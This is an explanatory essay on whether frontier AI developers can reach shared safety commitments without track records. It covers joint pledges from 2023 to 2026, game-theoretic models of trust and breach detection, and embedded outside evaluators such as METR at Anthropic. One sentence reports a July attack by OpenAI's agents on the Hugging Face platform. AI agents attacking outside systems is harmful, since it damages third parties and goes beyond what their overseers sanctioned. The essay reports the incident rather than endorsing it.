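# Can frontier AI developers agree shared safety commitments without a track record?

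## Who the developers are and what they have promised together

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Perhaps a dozen companies do so at the end of 2026, most of them in the United States and China, and they compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. Since 2023, many of them have signed joint safety statements on what they will test, what they will disclose and when they will hold a model back. Most of these statements are not legally binding, and most of the signatories are too young to have shown how they behave when keeping a promise would hurt their business. Companies, officials and researchers disagree about whether such firms can reach terms that bind them jointly, and about what would make them comply.

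### Old parents, young firms

Two of the best-known developers are units of older companies. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google, founded in 1998, bought it in 2014 and merged it with another in-house research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Meta was founded as Facebook in 2004 and opened its AI laboratory in 2013. Such a unit can lose money for years without endangering its parent. The parent also has a long history with regulators, auditors and industry bodies, which an outsider may count for or against it.

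OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Mistral in Paris, DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and Elon Musk's xAI all began in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in 2026, so some recent documents refer to SpaceX instead of xAI.

The newest companies were founded after their older rivals signed the first joint pledges in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, launched Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. These companies belong in the discussion more because of their founders' and investors' aims than because of their models' performance so far.

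### Company policies, pledges and agreements

The word "commitment" covers quite different kinds of promises. The most common is a company's own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, the earliest in September 2023. The frameworks are broadly similar. All twelve describe limits on how the company will release a risky model, and eleven describe how it will prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

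The twelve safety frameworks differ in their details. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that manipulate people or pursue aims of their own, Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Cohere's deals largely with malware and discriminatory outputs. All twelve also allow for revisions. A company that writes its own framework can change it without anyone else's agreement, and no competitor has given anything in return for it, so these frameworks are not shared commitments, even when they closely resemble each other.

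A shared safety commitment is a safety term that several developers accept together, in the same words, whether or not it is legally binding. Companies can make such a commitment by each giving the same pledge to a government. The first pledge of this kind for frontier AI came in July 2023, when seven companies gave the White House a common list of undertakings. Eight more followed in September, as Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) recounts; the list included testing before release, protection against insider threats and the labelling of AI-generated content. The companies have no formal obligation to one another, but each knows exactly what its rivals have accepted and can object in public if they fall short.

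The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the pledge that the British and South Korean governments brought to their summit that May, commits each signatory to publishing its own safety framework. According to the UK government, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot sufficiently mitigate its risks. All of them must therefore set a limit on acceptable risk, but each company decides what that limit is.

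Governments, or bodies close to them, are more closely involved in some pledges. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes a Chinese text of December 2024 that resembles the Seoul commitments and in places repeats their language. A state-linked think tank, the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, announced it, though the text describes the commitments as industry self-regulation. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the European Commission had accepted a voluntary code as an official way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's AI law. Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines than companies that stay out. The Commission keeps the list of signatories and lets a company accept only part of the code. xAI, for example, accepted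 only the chapter on safety and security.

The remaining kind is an agreement that companies make with one another, and there are few of these. Shortly after the first White House pledge, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice, as Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* notes. Its members signed something closer to a contract in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members tell each other about flaws in their models (such as ways of getting round the safeguards), threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing this information is useful, but it is the easy part, because the agreement doesn't limit what any member may build or release.

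Competition law probably explains some of the scarcity of joint commitments. Rivals who jointly decide to delay a product can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. This has led to interest in an antitrust waiver, which is a government assurance that it will not prosecute a specified kind of cooperation between competitors as collusion. It has also led to interest in a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry-run body that sets and polices rules for its members, with or without a government supervisor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, free of government control, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

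In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them and notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. In November, ten companies joined six heads of state or government in the Paris Call, and Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists them all. Unlike the earlier pledges, the Paris Call also includes a promise by governments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

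| Date | Commitment | Form | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Pledge to the US government | 7, and 8 more in September 2023 | Akin Gump |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Body founded by companies | 4 founders | Akin Gump |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Pledge to the UK and South Korean governments | 16, later 20 | UK government, METR |
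| December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Pledge through a state-linked think tank | 17 | Singer |
| March 2025 | Forum's information-sharing agreement | Agreement between companies | Member firms of the Forum | Frontier Model Forum |
| August 2025 (date of EU confirmation) | EU code of practice | Voluntary code tied to the AI Act | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | Bertuzzi, European Commission |
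| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Pledge to the US government | 6 | Hindustan Times |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Declaration with 6 governments | 10 | A Haber |

The table leaves out two recent texts that contain little about what a developer must do to make its models safe. Frontier companies endorsed a set of commitments in New Delhi in February 2026, but TIME found that these stressed sharing data on how people use AI and did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. In December 2026, King Charles presented a set of principles, with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the contributors. These are a statement of values, and Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

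OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part in every arrangement in the table except the Chinese one. That gives them a fair number of prior joint arrangements, meaning earlier bodies, pledges or contracts through which the same companies have worked together. OpenAI and DeepSeek have none in common. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are missing from the company lists of the EU code, the Accord and the Paris Call. None of these texts came from full sector-level bargaining, the negotiation of one set of terms for a whole industry instead of each company setting its own. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, as BetaKit reported, and Microsoft attended the White House meeting in September without signing.

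### Why a signature may not be enough

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a compact way to state the difficulty. Suppose developers A and B have agreed to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test. Each can keep or break the agreement. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | R, R | S, T |
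| **A breaks** | T, S | P, P |

Each developer gets R if both keep the agreement and P if both break it. If only one breaks it, that developer releases early, takes the customers and gets T, while the one that kept the agreement gets S.

If T > R > P > S, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. If B keeps the agreement, A gets T by breaking it and only R by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets P by also breaking it and only S by keeping it. Confidence in B's honesty does not help, because it only gives A reason to expect T from breaking the agreement.

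Now suppose R is larger than T, with P still above S. A developer might see it this way if it expected a reckless release to hurt everyone, itself included, by more than the lead was worth. This is an assurance game: each party prefers to keep the agreement, but only if it expects the other to keep it. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B keeping. A does better by keeping when pR + (1 − p)S exceeds pT + (1 − p)P, which rearranges to

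p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With the invented payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, A does better by cooperating only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will cooperate. B's reputation matters here because it changes p, the probability A assigns to B cooperating.

More signatories make this harder. Suppose the agreement is worthwhile only if everyone keeps it, and each of the six companies in the Accord thinks each of the other five is 90% likely to keep it, independently of the rest. The chance that all five do is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, which is below the two-thirds in the example. Adding one newcomer that nobody knows anything about would lower that chance further.

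Cooperation is also possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties face it repeatedly. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next round relative to the present one, allowing for the chance that it goes out of business. If a breach ends cooperation for good, a company that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, while one that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round. The company does at least as well by keeping the agreement when δ is at least (T − R) / (T − P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is one half. A start-up that must ship a leading model before its money runs out may well have a δ below that, and a division of Google probably does not. The calculation assumes that the other side notices the breach.

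Outsiders can't easily tell which game the developers are in. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk publicly supported him, as ETV Bharat reported. People in an assurance game would do that, but so would people in a prisoner's dilemma, since each of them gains if the others slow down. Their conduct under an agreement would be better evidence.

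### What a two-year-old company could show

A track record is the observable history of a company keeping or breaking earlier commitments. No developer has a long one for shared commitments on frontier safety. The earliest in the table dates from July 2023, so Google's record on them is no longer than Anthropic's. Google's longer history as a company is useful only to the extent that its conduct in other fields predicts its conduct on frontier safety.

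A company founded in 2024 could still build a substantial track record by publishing a safety framework by the date it had named, releasing the test results the framework calls for with each model, letting outside evaluators in before a launch, and disclosing an incident that nobody would otherwise have discovered. Its founders also have track records from previous jobs, but a person's conduct at OpenAI is weak evidence about a firm with different investors and a different board. A company that has released little has had few opportunities to do any of this, so the absence of broken commitments shows only that it hasn't been tested.

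The Accord's signatories met US officials on 3 December 2026 and accepted deadlines of the end of that month for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because these deadlines are short, observers can see within weeks whether a firm of any age has met them. But hiring an auditor on time is weak evidence that a firm would stop developing a dangerous model, and a promise to stop produces no evidence until a model reaches the threshold. On the terms that matter most, an established developer may therefore have almost as thin a record as a new one.

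There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first is that trust has to come first, so companies should begin with small joint arrangements and move to larger ones as they gain reason to expect each other to comply. The second is that checking can replace trust. For instance, developers could host embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access, so that companies need not rely on a rival's reputation. The third is that only governments can enforce shared terms, because only they can impose penalties large enough that every developer, including those that never signed, does better when all keep the terms than when it alone ignores them. The fourth is that the leading companies should not write the terms at all, since rules they would happily keep may favor them and burden later entrants.

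## The view that trust has to be built first

An early and detailed case for building trust first came from inside OpenAI, two years before Anthropic existed. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that competing developers may each invest less in safety than they would like, and that each would invest more if it had good reason to expect the others to do the same. They say a developer "cooperates" when it keeps up an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social impact, even if it competes with its rivals in everything else.

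### Why a company may spend less on safety than it wants to

In most industries, a firm that sells dangerous products loses customers, pays damages or faces a regulator. Askell and colleagues expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and developers and regulators cannot measure it well either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

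Competition then weakens whatever incentive is left. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and finishing first is worth more than finishing second. If one of them cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut their testing too. Once they all do, they are in roughly the same order as before, but each is about to release a riskier system. In the worst case, this continues until even the winner barely gains from winning.

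A price war has the same structure, since each firm undercuts the others and all of them earn less. But customers benefit, and competition law exists partly to protect that benefit. A race to cut testing harms the public as well as the companies, so cooperation to prevent it is easier to defend.

The argument holds only if moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Companies that enter late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets they do better than the leader. The problem is worse when the leading companies are close together, because cutting corners is then more likely to change who wins.

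Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, this is because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum safety standard to a level most people accept. The comparison is slightly awkward for the view that trust has to be built first, because drug companies' trust in one another plays little part in this outcome.

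### Five factors and the trust threshold

In Askell and colleagues' payoff table, a company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. These correspond to R, S, T and P in the game between developers A and B. A fifth quantity, *p*, is the probability that one company assigns to the other's cooperation. Each of the five factors Askell and colleagues describe is a change in one of these quantities that favors cooperation.

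The trust threshold in the assurance game shows how much each change helps. As before, A does better by keeping the agreement when

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

If R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, the threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or about 0.67. If an arrangement to protect a company that is the only one keeping its word raises S to 3, the threshold falls to 1 / (2 + 1), or about 0.33. A newcomer that A considers 50% likely to comply is too risky a partner in the first case but acceptable in the second.

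| Factor | What changes | Example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | A is more confident that B will cooperate | p rises | Still 0.67, but A is more likely to reach it |
| Shared Upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | R rises from 10 to 12 | 0.50 |
| Low Exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | S rises from 0 to 3 | 0.33 |
| Low Advantage | Exploiting the other's cooperation gains less | T falls from 8 to 6 | 0.50 |
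| Shared Downside | Mutual defection is worse | P falls from 4 to 2 | 0.50 |

A two-point improvement in S would also have given 0.50. A one-point change in R or T lowers the threshold slightly more than a one-point change in S or P (to 0.57 rather than 0.60), but with changes of three points or more, S and P have the larger effect. Raising R or lowering T reduces the threshold but never removes it, whereas once S is above P, A should keep the agreement whatever it thinks of B. Reducing exposure can therefore substitute for a track record, so it is especially useful when one of the parties is new.

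OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper, illustrates low exposure with an EU directive that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. A manufacturer that switched had little to fear from a rival that didn't, because the rival couldn't sell its products in the EU. The example of low advantage is the USB connector, since a company that departs from the standard makes a plug that fits almost nothing. The example of shared downside is the American nuclear industry, which set up its own inspection body after the accident at Three Mile Island. These examples support the factors better than they support starting with trust. The solder law and the incompatibility of non-standard plugs gave companies reasons to comply that didn't depend on trusting each other.

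Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If A can see that B would lose little by cooperating, A should think B's cooperation more likely, which gives A more reason to cooperate, and so on. Askell and colleagues warn that this also works in reverse, because one company's visible loss of confidence gives the other a reason to lose confidence too. Safety agreements are especially prone to this because compliance is often a matter of degree, and a company can fall short without intending to or knowing it. A rival that treats every shortfall as a betrayal may end an agreement both wanted to keep. It therefore helps to forgive some shortfalls, though a company that forgives too readily invites real cheating.

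### What the companies could do about it

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies. One is to correct mistaken beliefs, including the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. It helps if companies know that they share a concern, and it helps more if each knows that the others know it. Another is to work together on things that would be useful to everyone, such as methods for proving that a system has certain properties, shared datasets for safety research and defenses against the misuse of synthetic media. This work would have to comply with competition law and avoid leaking sensitive information.

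They also want developers to open more of their work to outsiders, for example by explaining release decisions, paying people to find flaws or letting visitors into the laboratory. They do not want everything opened, since some models and data are dangerous or private. The remaining strategy is to reward high standards and penalize low ones. Possible incentives include public praise and criticism, money from customers and philanthropists, legal penalties and early access to the newest computing hardware.

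The Frontier Model Forum, with its research program and agreement to share information about threats, is close to what the second and third strategies describe. The fourth goes well beyond what companies can do by trusting each other. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) summarizes a review he wrote with Seth Baum that sorts possible solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organization by the community concerned. They found no single approach adequate for every case. Self-organization should be easiest where individual and common interests mostly coincide, as with shared technical platforms, and harder in a race to develop AI.

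### Starting small

A new company can show that it keeps agreements only by making some, but its rivals may refuse to make one with it until it has shown this. If company A needs to think the new company, B, is 67% likely to comply, and thinks it is only 40% likely, A declines. B then has no chance to show A that it would comply, so A's estimate is still 40% a year later.

The standard answer in game theory is to start with an agreement so minor that a breach would hardly matter, and to raise the stakes as long as both sides comply. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who are uncertain about each other, jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and can cooperate or betray at any time. Watson's later paper on the same problem, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that two partners who are both willing to cooperate can do so however pessimistic they are about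 each other at the start. If this carries over to AI developers, low initial trust justifies starting small but not excluding a newcomer.

The stakes have to rise slowly, however. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explain why with a model in which one party sets the stakes of each round, α, between 0 and 1, and the other cooperates or betrays. If the second party cooperates in a round of length one, both receive α. If it betrays, it receives α*x*, the first party loses an amount proportional to α, and the relationship ends. Only the second party knows *x*, its temptation to betray. If δ is the weight it puts on the next round, cooperating forever at full stakes is worth 1 / (1 − δ) to it. It can be a permanent partner if its *x* is no higher than this, but will otherwise betray sooner or later.

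The first party would like the unreliable type to betray early, while α is small, but that type can behave well and wait for α to grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ = 0.9, so that the dividing line is x = 10, and that the partner's x is 12. Betraying now yields 12α. Waiting one round yields α now and then 0.9 × 12 times the next round's stakes. The partner does better by waiting if the stakes are about to rise by more than about 2%. A steady schedule that makes it reveal itself at once must therefore raise the stakes more slowly than that, and would take about 125 rounds to go from a tenth of full stakes to full. Less regular schedules, such as a small first test followed by a long pause, can be quicker, but they all take time.

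A partner that is more strongly tempted to betray is easier to catch. With x = 20, it betrays at once whenever the stakes rise at a steady rate of less than about 5.6% a round. The hardest partner to identify is only slightly too tempted to be reliable, and many companies under commercial pressure may be like this.

Laboratory experiments give the general idea some support. Hua and Watson describe one by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in which subjects played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and could choose how much of the stakes to put in each round. They tended to start small in order to cooperate. In another experiment, by Ye and colleagues, groups played a game in which the result depends on the smallest contribution, and gradually rising stakes were associated with more cooperation. That game resembles a safety agreement that one careless developer could ruin for everyone.

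*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) found, in theory and in experiments, that taking gradual steps sometimes leaves the parties with less in total than a choice between full trust and none. This could matter for AI partly because a small agreement gives the public little protection while it lasts. If two developers would have kept a strong agreement from the first day, spending two years exchanging notes on minor flaws first would delay the protection it offers.

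### What repeated alliances show

Research on business alliances offers some evidence on whether familiarity makes companies more trusting. Gulati (1995), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, studied alliances that firms in several industries formed between 1970 and 1989. An alliance can be based on a contract alone, or the partners can also take ownership stakes (equity), which give each of them more control and a share in the result. Alliances that included joint research and development were more likely to involve equity, but firms that had allied with each other before were less likely to use it. Gulati interprets this as trust from the earlier alliance partly replacing equity.

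This fits the trust-first view well, but it doesn't measure trust directly. Firms that had a bad experience together probably didn't ally again, so the repeated alliances may mostly be between firms that would have got on well from the start. Firms that have worked together might also write better contracts the second time.

Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, measured trust more directly by asking buyers at Ford and Chrysler whether particular suppliers were fair, kept promises and would take advantage of them. Across the 143 relationships they analyzed, trust was no higher where the companies had traded for longer, contrary to what they had expected. The length of contact between the buyer and the supplier's current representative also appeared at first to have no effect.

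Gulati and Sytch then looked for a delayed effect and found one for personal contact. After about 25 months, longer contact between the two representatives was associated with higher trust. The effect was stronger where the two organizations had similar cultures and procedures. Gulati and Sytch interpret the first two years as a trial period in which people haven't yet seen enough to judge. But they found the 25-month point by trying a range of dates after their original hypothesis had failed, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general pattern.

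The result for company history is also less discouraging than it looks, because it is little evidence of how two young companies come to trust each other. About four-fifths of the pairs in the study had dealt with each other for more than ten years, and only nine pairs for fewer than five. If trust develops mainly in the first few years, this sample could hardly have shown it. The study does suggest that a thirty-year relationship is not much better than a fifteen-year one, which would limit the advantage that Google's or Microsoft's age gives them.

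Carmakers and their suppliers also aren't rivals. A supplier benefits when the carmaker sells more cars, while a frontier developer may benefit when a competitor has a setback. Even if two years of regular contact is enough for a buyer to trust a supplier, competitors with more to gain from a betrayal might need longer.

### Small steps and fast progress

Most of these results assume a long relationship. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game, in which a company has little chance to reward cooperation or punish defection. This is an important exception to their general view that repeated interaction is a reason for optimism.

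The timing already looks tight for the newest companies. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati announced in February 2025, would reach 25 months of contact with its rivals only in March 2027, even if its staff had met theirs regularly from the start. The slow schedules in Hua and Watson's model would take even longer. If each round were a major model release and a company made six a year, 125 rounds would take more than twenty years. The figure of 125 rounds comes from invented payoffs and isn't a forecast, but it is hard to find payoffs that make a barely unreliable partner reveal itself within two or three releases.

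Another problem with applying the model to AI is that developers only partly control how quickly the stakes rise, whereas Watson's partners decide this together. Developers can decide how quickly their agreement grows, but the gain from breaking it also depends on what the next generation of models can do. If that gain jumps, an agreement that was still small last month may suddenly cover an enormously valuable model, and a company that had complied while waiting for a good time to break the agreement would then have an opportunity to do so.

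Keeping easy promises is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Suppose A starts with even odds on whether B is reliable, meaning that B would keep a demanding agreement. Reliable companies keep an easy promise 99% of the time, and unreliable ones keep it 90% of the time. After B has kept five such promises, A should think it about 62% likely that B is reliable, still below the 0.67 threshold in the earlier example. If B had instead kept a single demanding promise, which 90% of reliable companies and only 20% of unreliable ones would keep, A's estimate would rise from 50% to about 82%.

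On the same figures, if B breaks just one promise that is easy to keep, A's estimate that B is reliable falls from 50% to about 9%, because reliable companies almost never do that. Small joint arrangements are therefore a reasonable way to find out which companies are careless or dishonest even when honesty is easy, but they reveal little about which company would hold back a profitable model.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, illustrates the problem. In it, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. That would be a very large concession, but OpenAI could keep the promise for years without giving up anything, as long as no such project came close. Its rivals would learn almost nothing from those years about what OpenAI would do if one did.

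Starting small would work better if the promises were limited in scope but still required a real sacrifice. Two developers could agree to delay one release by a few weeks while an outside team completes a test, or to disclose an embarrassing failure within a set number of days. Askell and colleagues recommend something similar for openness. They say it works best when the parties increase it step by step, since neither then has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. A young company could do this as easily as an old one, but it would have to accept a real loss early on, when it is least able to absorb it, and the other side would have to notice whether it had complied.

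### Former colleagues as competitors

A company with no history of its own may still have founders whom its rivals know well. Many of these connections were formed at OpenAI. Jack Clark worked there before he co-founded Anthropic. In the short summary that OpenAI published in 2019, he, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage argued that competitors should build trust through transparency and joint research. Anthropic was only about two years old when it helped to launch the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023.

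Anthropic's case shows that a young company can enter a joint arrangement early. Former colleagues may have let Anthropic in because they knew its founders, but it was also already one of the few companies with a highly capable model, and a forum for frontier developers would have looked odd without it. We therefore can't tell from this case how much personal acquaintance mattered.

Elon Musk's history with OpenAI is less friendly. He helped found it in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started xAI as a competitor in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. A dispute like that gives both sides strong opinions about each other's promises before their companies have agreed to anything. Yet both men publicly supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, so personal hostility evidently doesn't prevent two people from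 endorsing the same proposal when doing so requires little of them.

Ilya Sutskever's case is harder to interpret. As a member of the OpenAI board, he supported its dismissal of Altman in November 2023, then said he regretted his part in it. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the following year to start Safe Superintelligence. The company's absence from the main joint texts of 2025 and 2026 could be related to this history. It could equally be because the company is small and has released little that such a text would cover.

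Research on other industries suggests that personal ties can either help or harm trust between companies. Gulati and Sytch found that long personal contact could support it. They also cite Brian Uzzi's study of 23 dress firms in New York, where abusing a close relationship tended to start a lasting feud. One interviewee told Uzzi that a man cheated this way would "stay in business just long enough to get even". By that account, a falling-out between former colleagues could leave a new company worse placed than one whose founders nobody knows.

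Even a good personal relationship gives a rival only part of the information it needs. Amodei and Altman may each have a well-informed opinion of whether the other means what he says, but neither can infer from that what the other's investors would demand if keeping an agreement threatened the company's survival. Gulati and Sytch measured contact between the current representatives of each firm because people in such jobs change regularly. Founders leave too, as some of OpenAI's have, and terms that depend on two people's confidence in each other may not last once either leaves.

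## The view that checking can replace trust

Competitors who know nothing about each other can still reach an agreement if each would quickly discover a breach by the other and the violator would then lose more than it had gained. On this view, a developer needs a reliable way to see what a rival is doing, but it doesn't have to judge the rival's character or wait for the two companies' staff to get to know each other.

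### How quickly a breach has to come to light

The earlier formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma applies when a breach is detected after one round. Suppose detection takes k rounds instead. A company that breaks the agreement gets T in each of those rounds, because its rival is still complying, and P in every round afterwards. As before, δ is the weight a company puts on the next round.

Keeping the agreement forever is worth

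R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Breaking it is worth

[T(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏP] / (1 − δ).

Keeping is at least as good when R ≥ T − δᵏ(T − P), which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 12, R = 10 and P = 4, the right-hand side is 2/8, or 0.25. If others discover a breach after one round, a company complies as long as its δ is at least 0.25, which is true of almost any company that expects to survive. If discovery takes three rounds, δ must be at least 0.63, the cube root of 0.25, and if it takes twelve, at least about 0.89.

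A company with a δ of 0.9 would therefore comply even if a breach stayed hidden for 13 rounds, while a company with a δ of 0.6 would comply only if discovery took no more than two rounds. A start-up short of money is likely to have the lower δ, so it may need faster checks than Google does.

The probability p, which measured A's confidence in B, doesn't appear in this condition. But A still has to believe that B cares enough about the future, which is a judgment about B's finances rather than its honesty. Each company also has to expect the other to comply at the start, because if both expect a breach, each does best by breaking the agreement immediately. The threat also has to be believable, and B may doubt that A would carry it out, since both companies would gain from forgiving a breach and starting again.

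The result fails if one breach could win the race outright. With δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement forever is worth 100, and a breach that the rival discovers after one round is worth 12 + 0.9 × 40 = 48. If the breach also has a probability w of giving the company a permanent lead worth 1,000, its value rises to 48 + 864w, which is more than 100 once w is above about 6%. The rival still finds out after one round, but by then it may be unable to respond.

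Some developers think a lead like that is possible. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says he strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors. If he is right, an agreement needs checks that reveal a breach while it is being prepared, and someone who can stop it. Stopping a breach at that stage corresponds to k = 0 in the formula, which makes the left-hand side 1 and gives every company a reason to comply.

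### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who watch only what a developer releases will usually learn of a breach late. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, cites Amodei's own statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If a round is a month, a four-month delay in detecting a breach requires a δ of at least 0.71. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can argue that its rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration shows up when the unreleased models are included.

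Embedded evaluators should shorten this delay. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside assessors offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's arrangement began within weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

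UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three levels. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. METR, the only evaluator at the top level, may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

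According to UA.News, OpenAI had promised its version but not yet put it in place. METR had already investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and published its findings in August. But investigating an incident afterwards doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice it.

The first large result came on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none to faster growth in training compute. The systems responsible were unreleased models, three of which had finished training since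 July, so competitors could not have learned of the acceleration from Anthropic's product announcements.

Competitors could learn less from the published text. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR also describes Anthropic's rights in this case as covering any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement.

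An evaluator with less access may find it easier to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

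Redactions may matter less to companies in an agreement than to the public. A rival mainly needs to know whether Anthropic kept its word, and an evaluator can confirm or deny that without publishing the training methods. The rival then has to trust the evaluator instead of Anthropic. That is probably easier to arrange, since twelve developers who share an evaluator need only twelve relationships of trust, instead of one for each of the 66 pairs of developers.

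Checking won't always give a clear yes or no. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The repeated-game model assumes that everyone can tell when a breach has occurred, but METR, with unusually good access, couldn't be sure whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

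METR has at least been willing to disagree with its host. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Among other things, it criticized the sample size and questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

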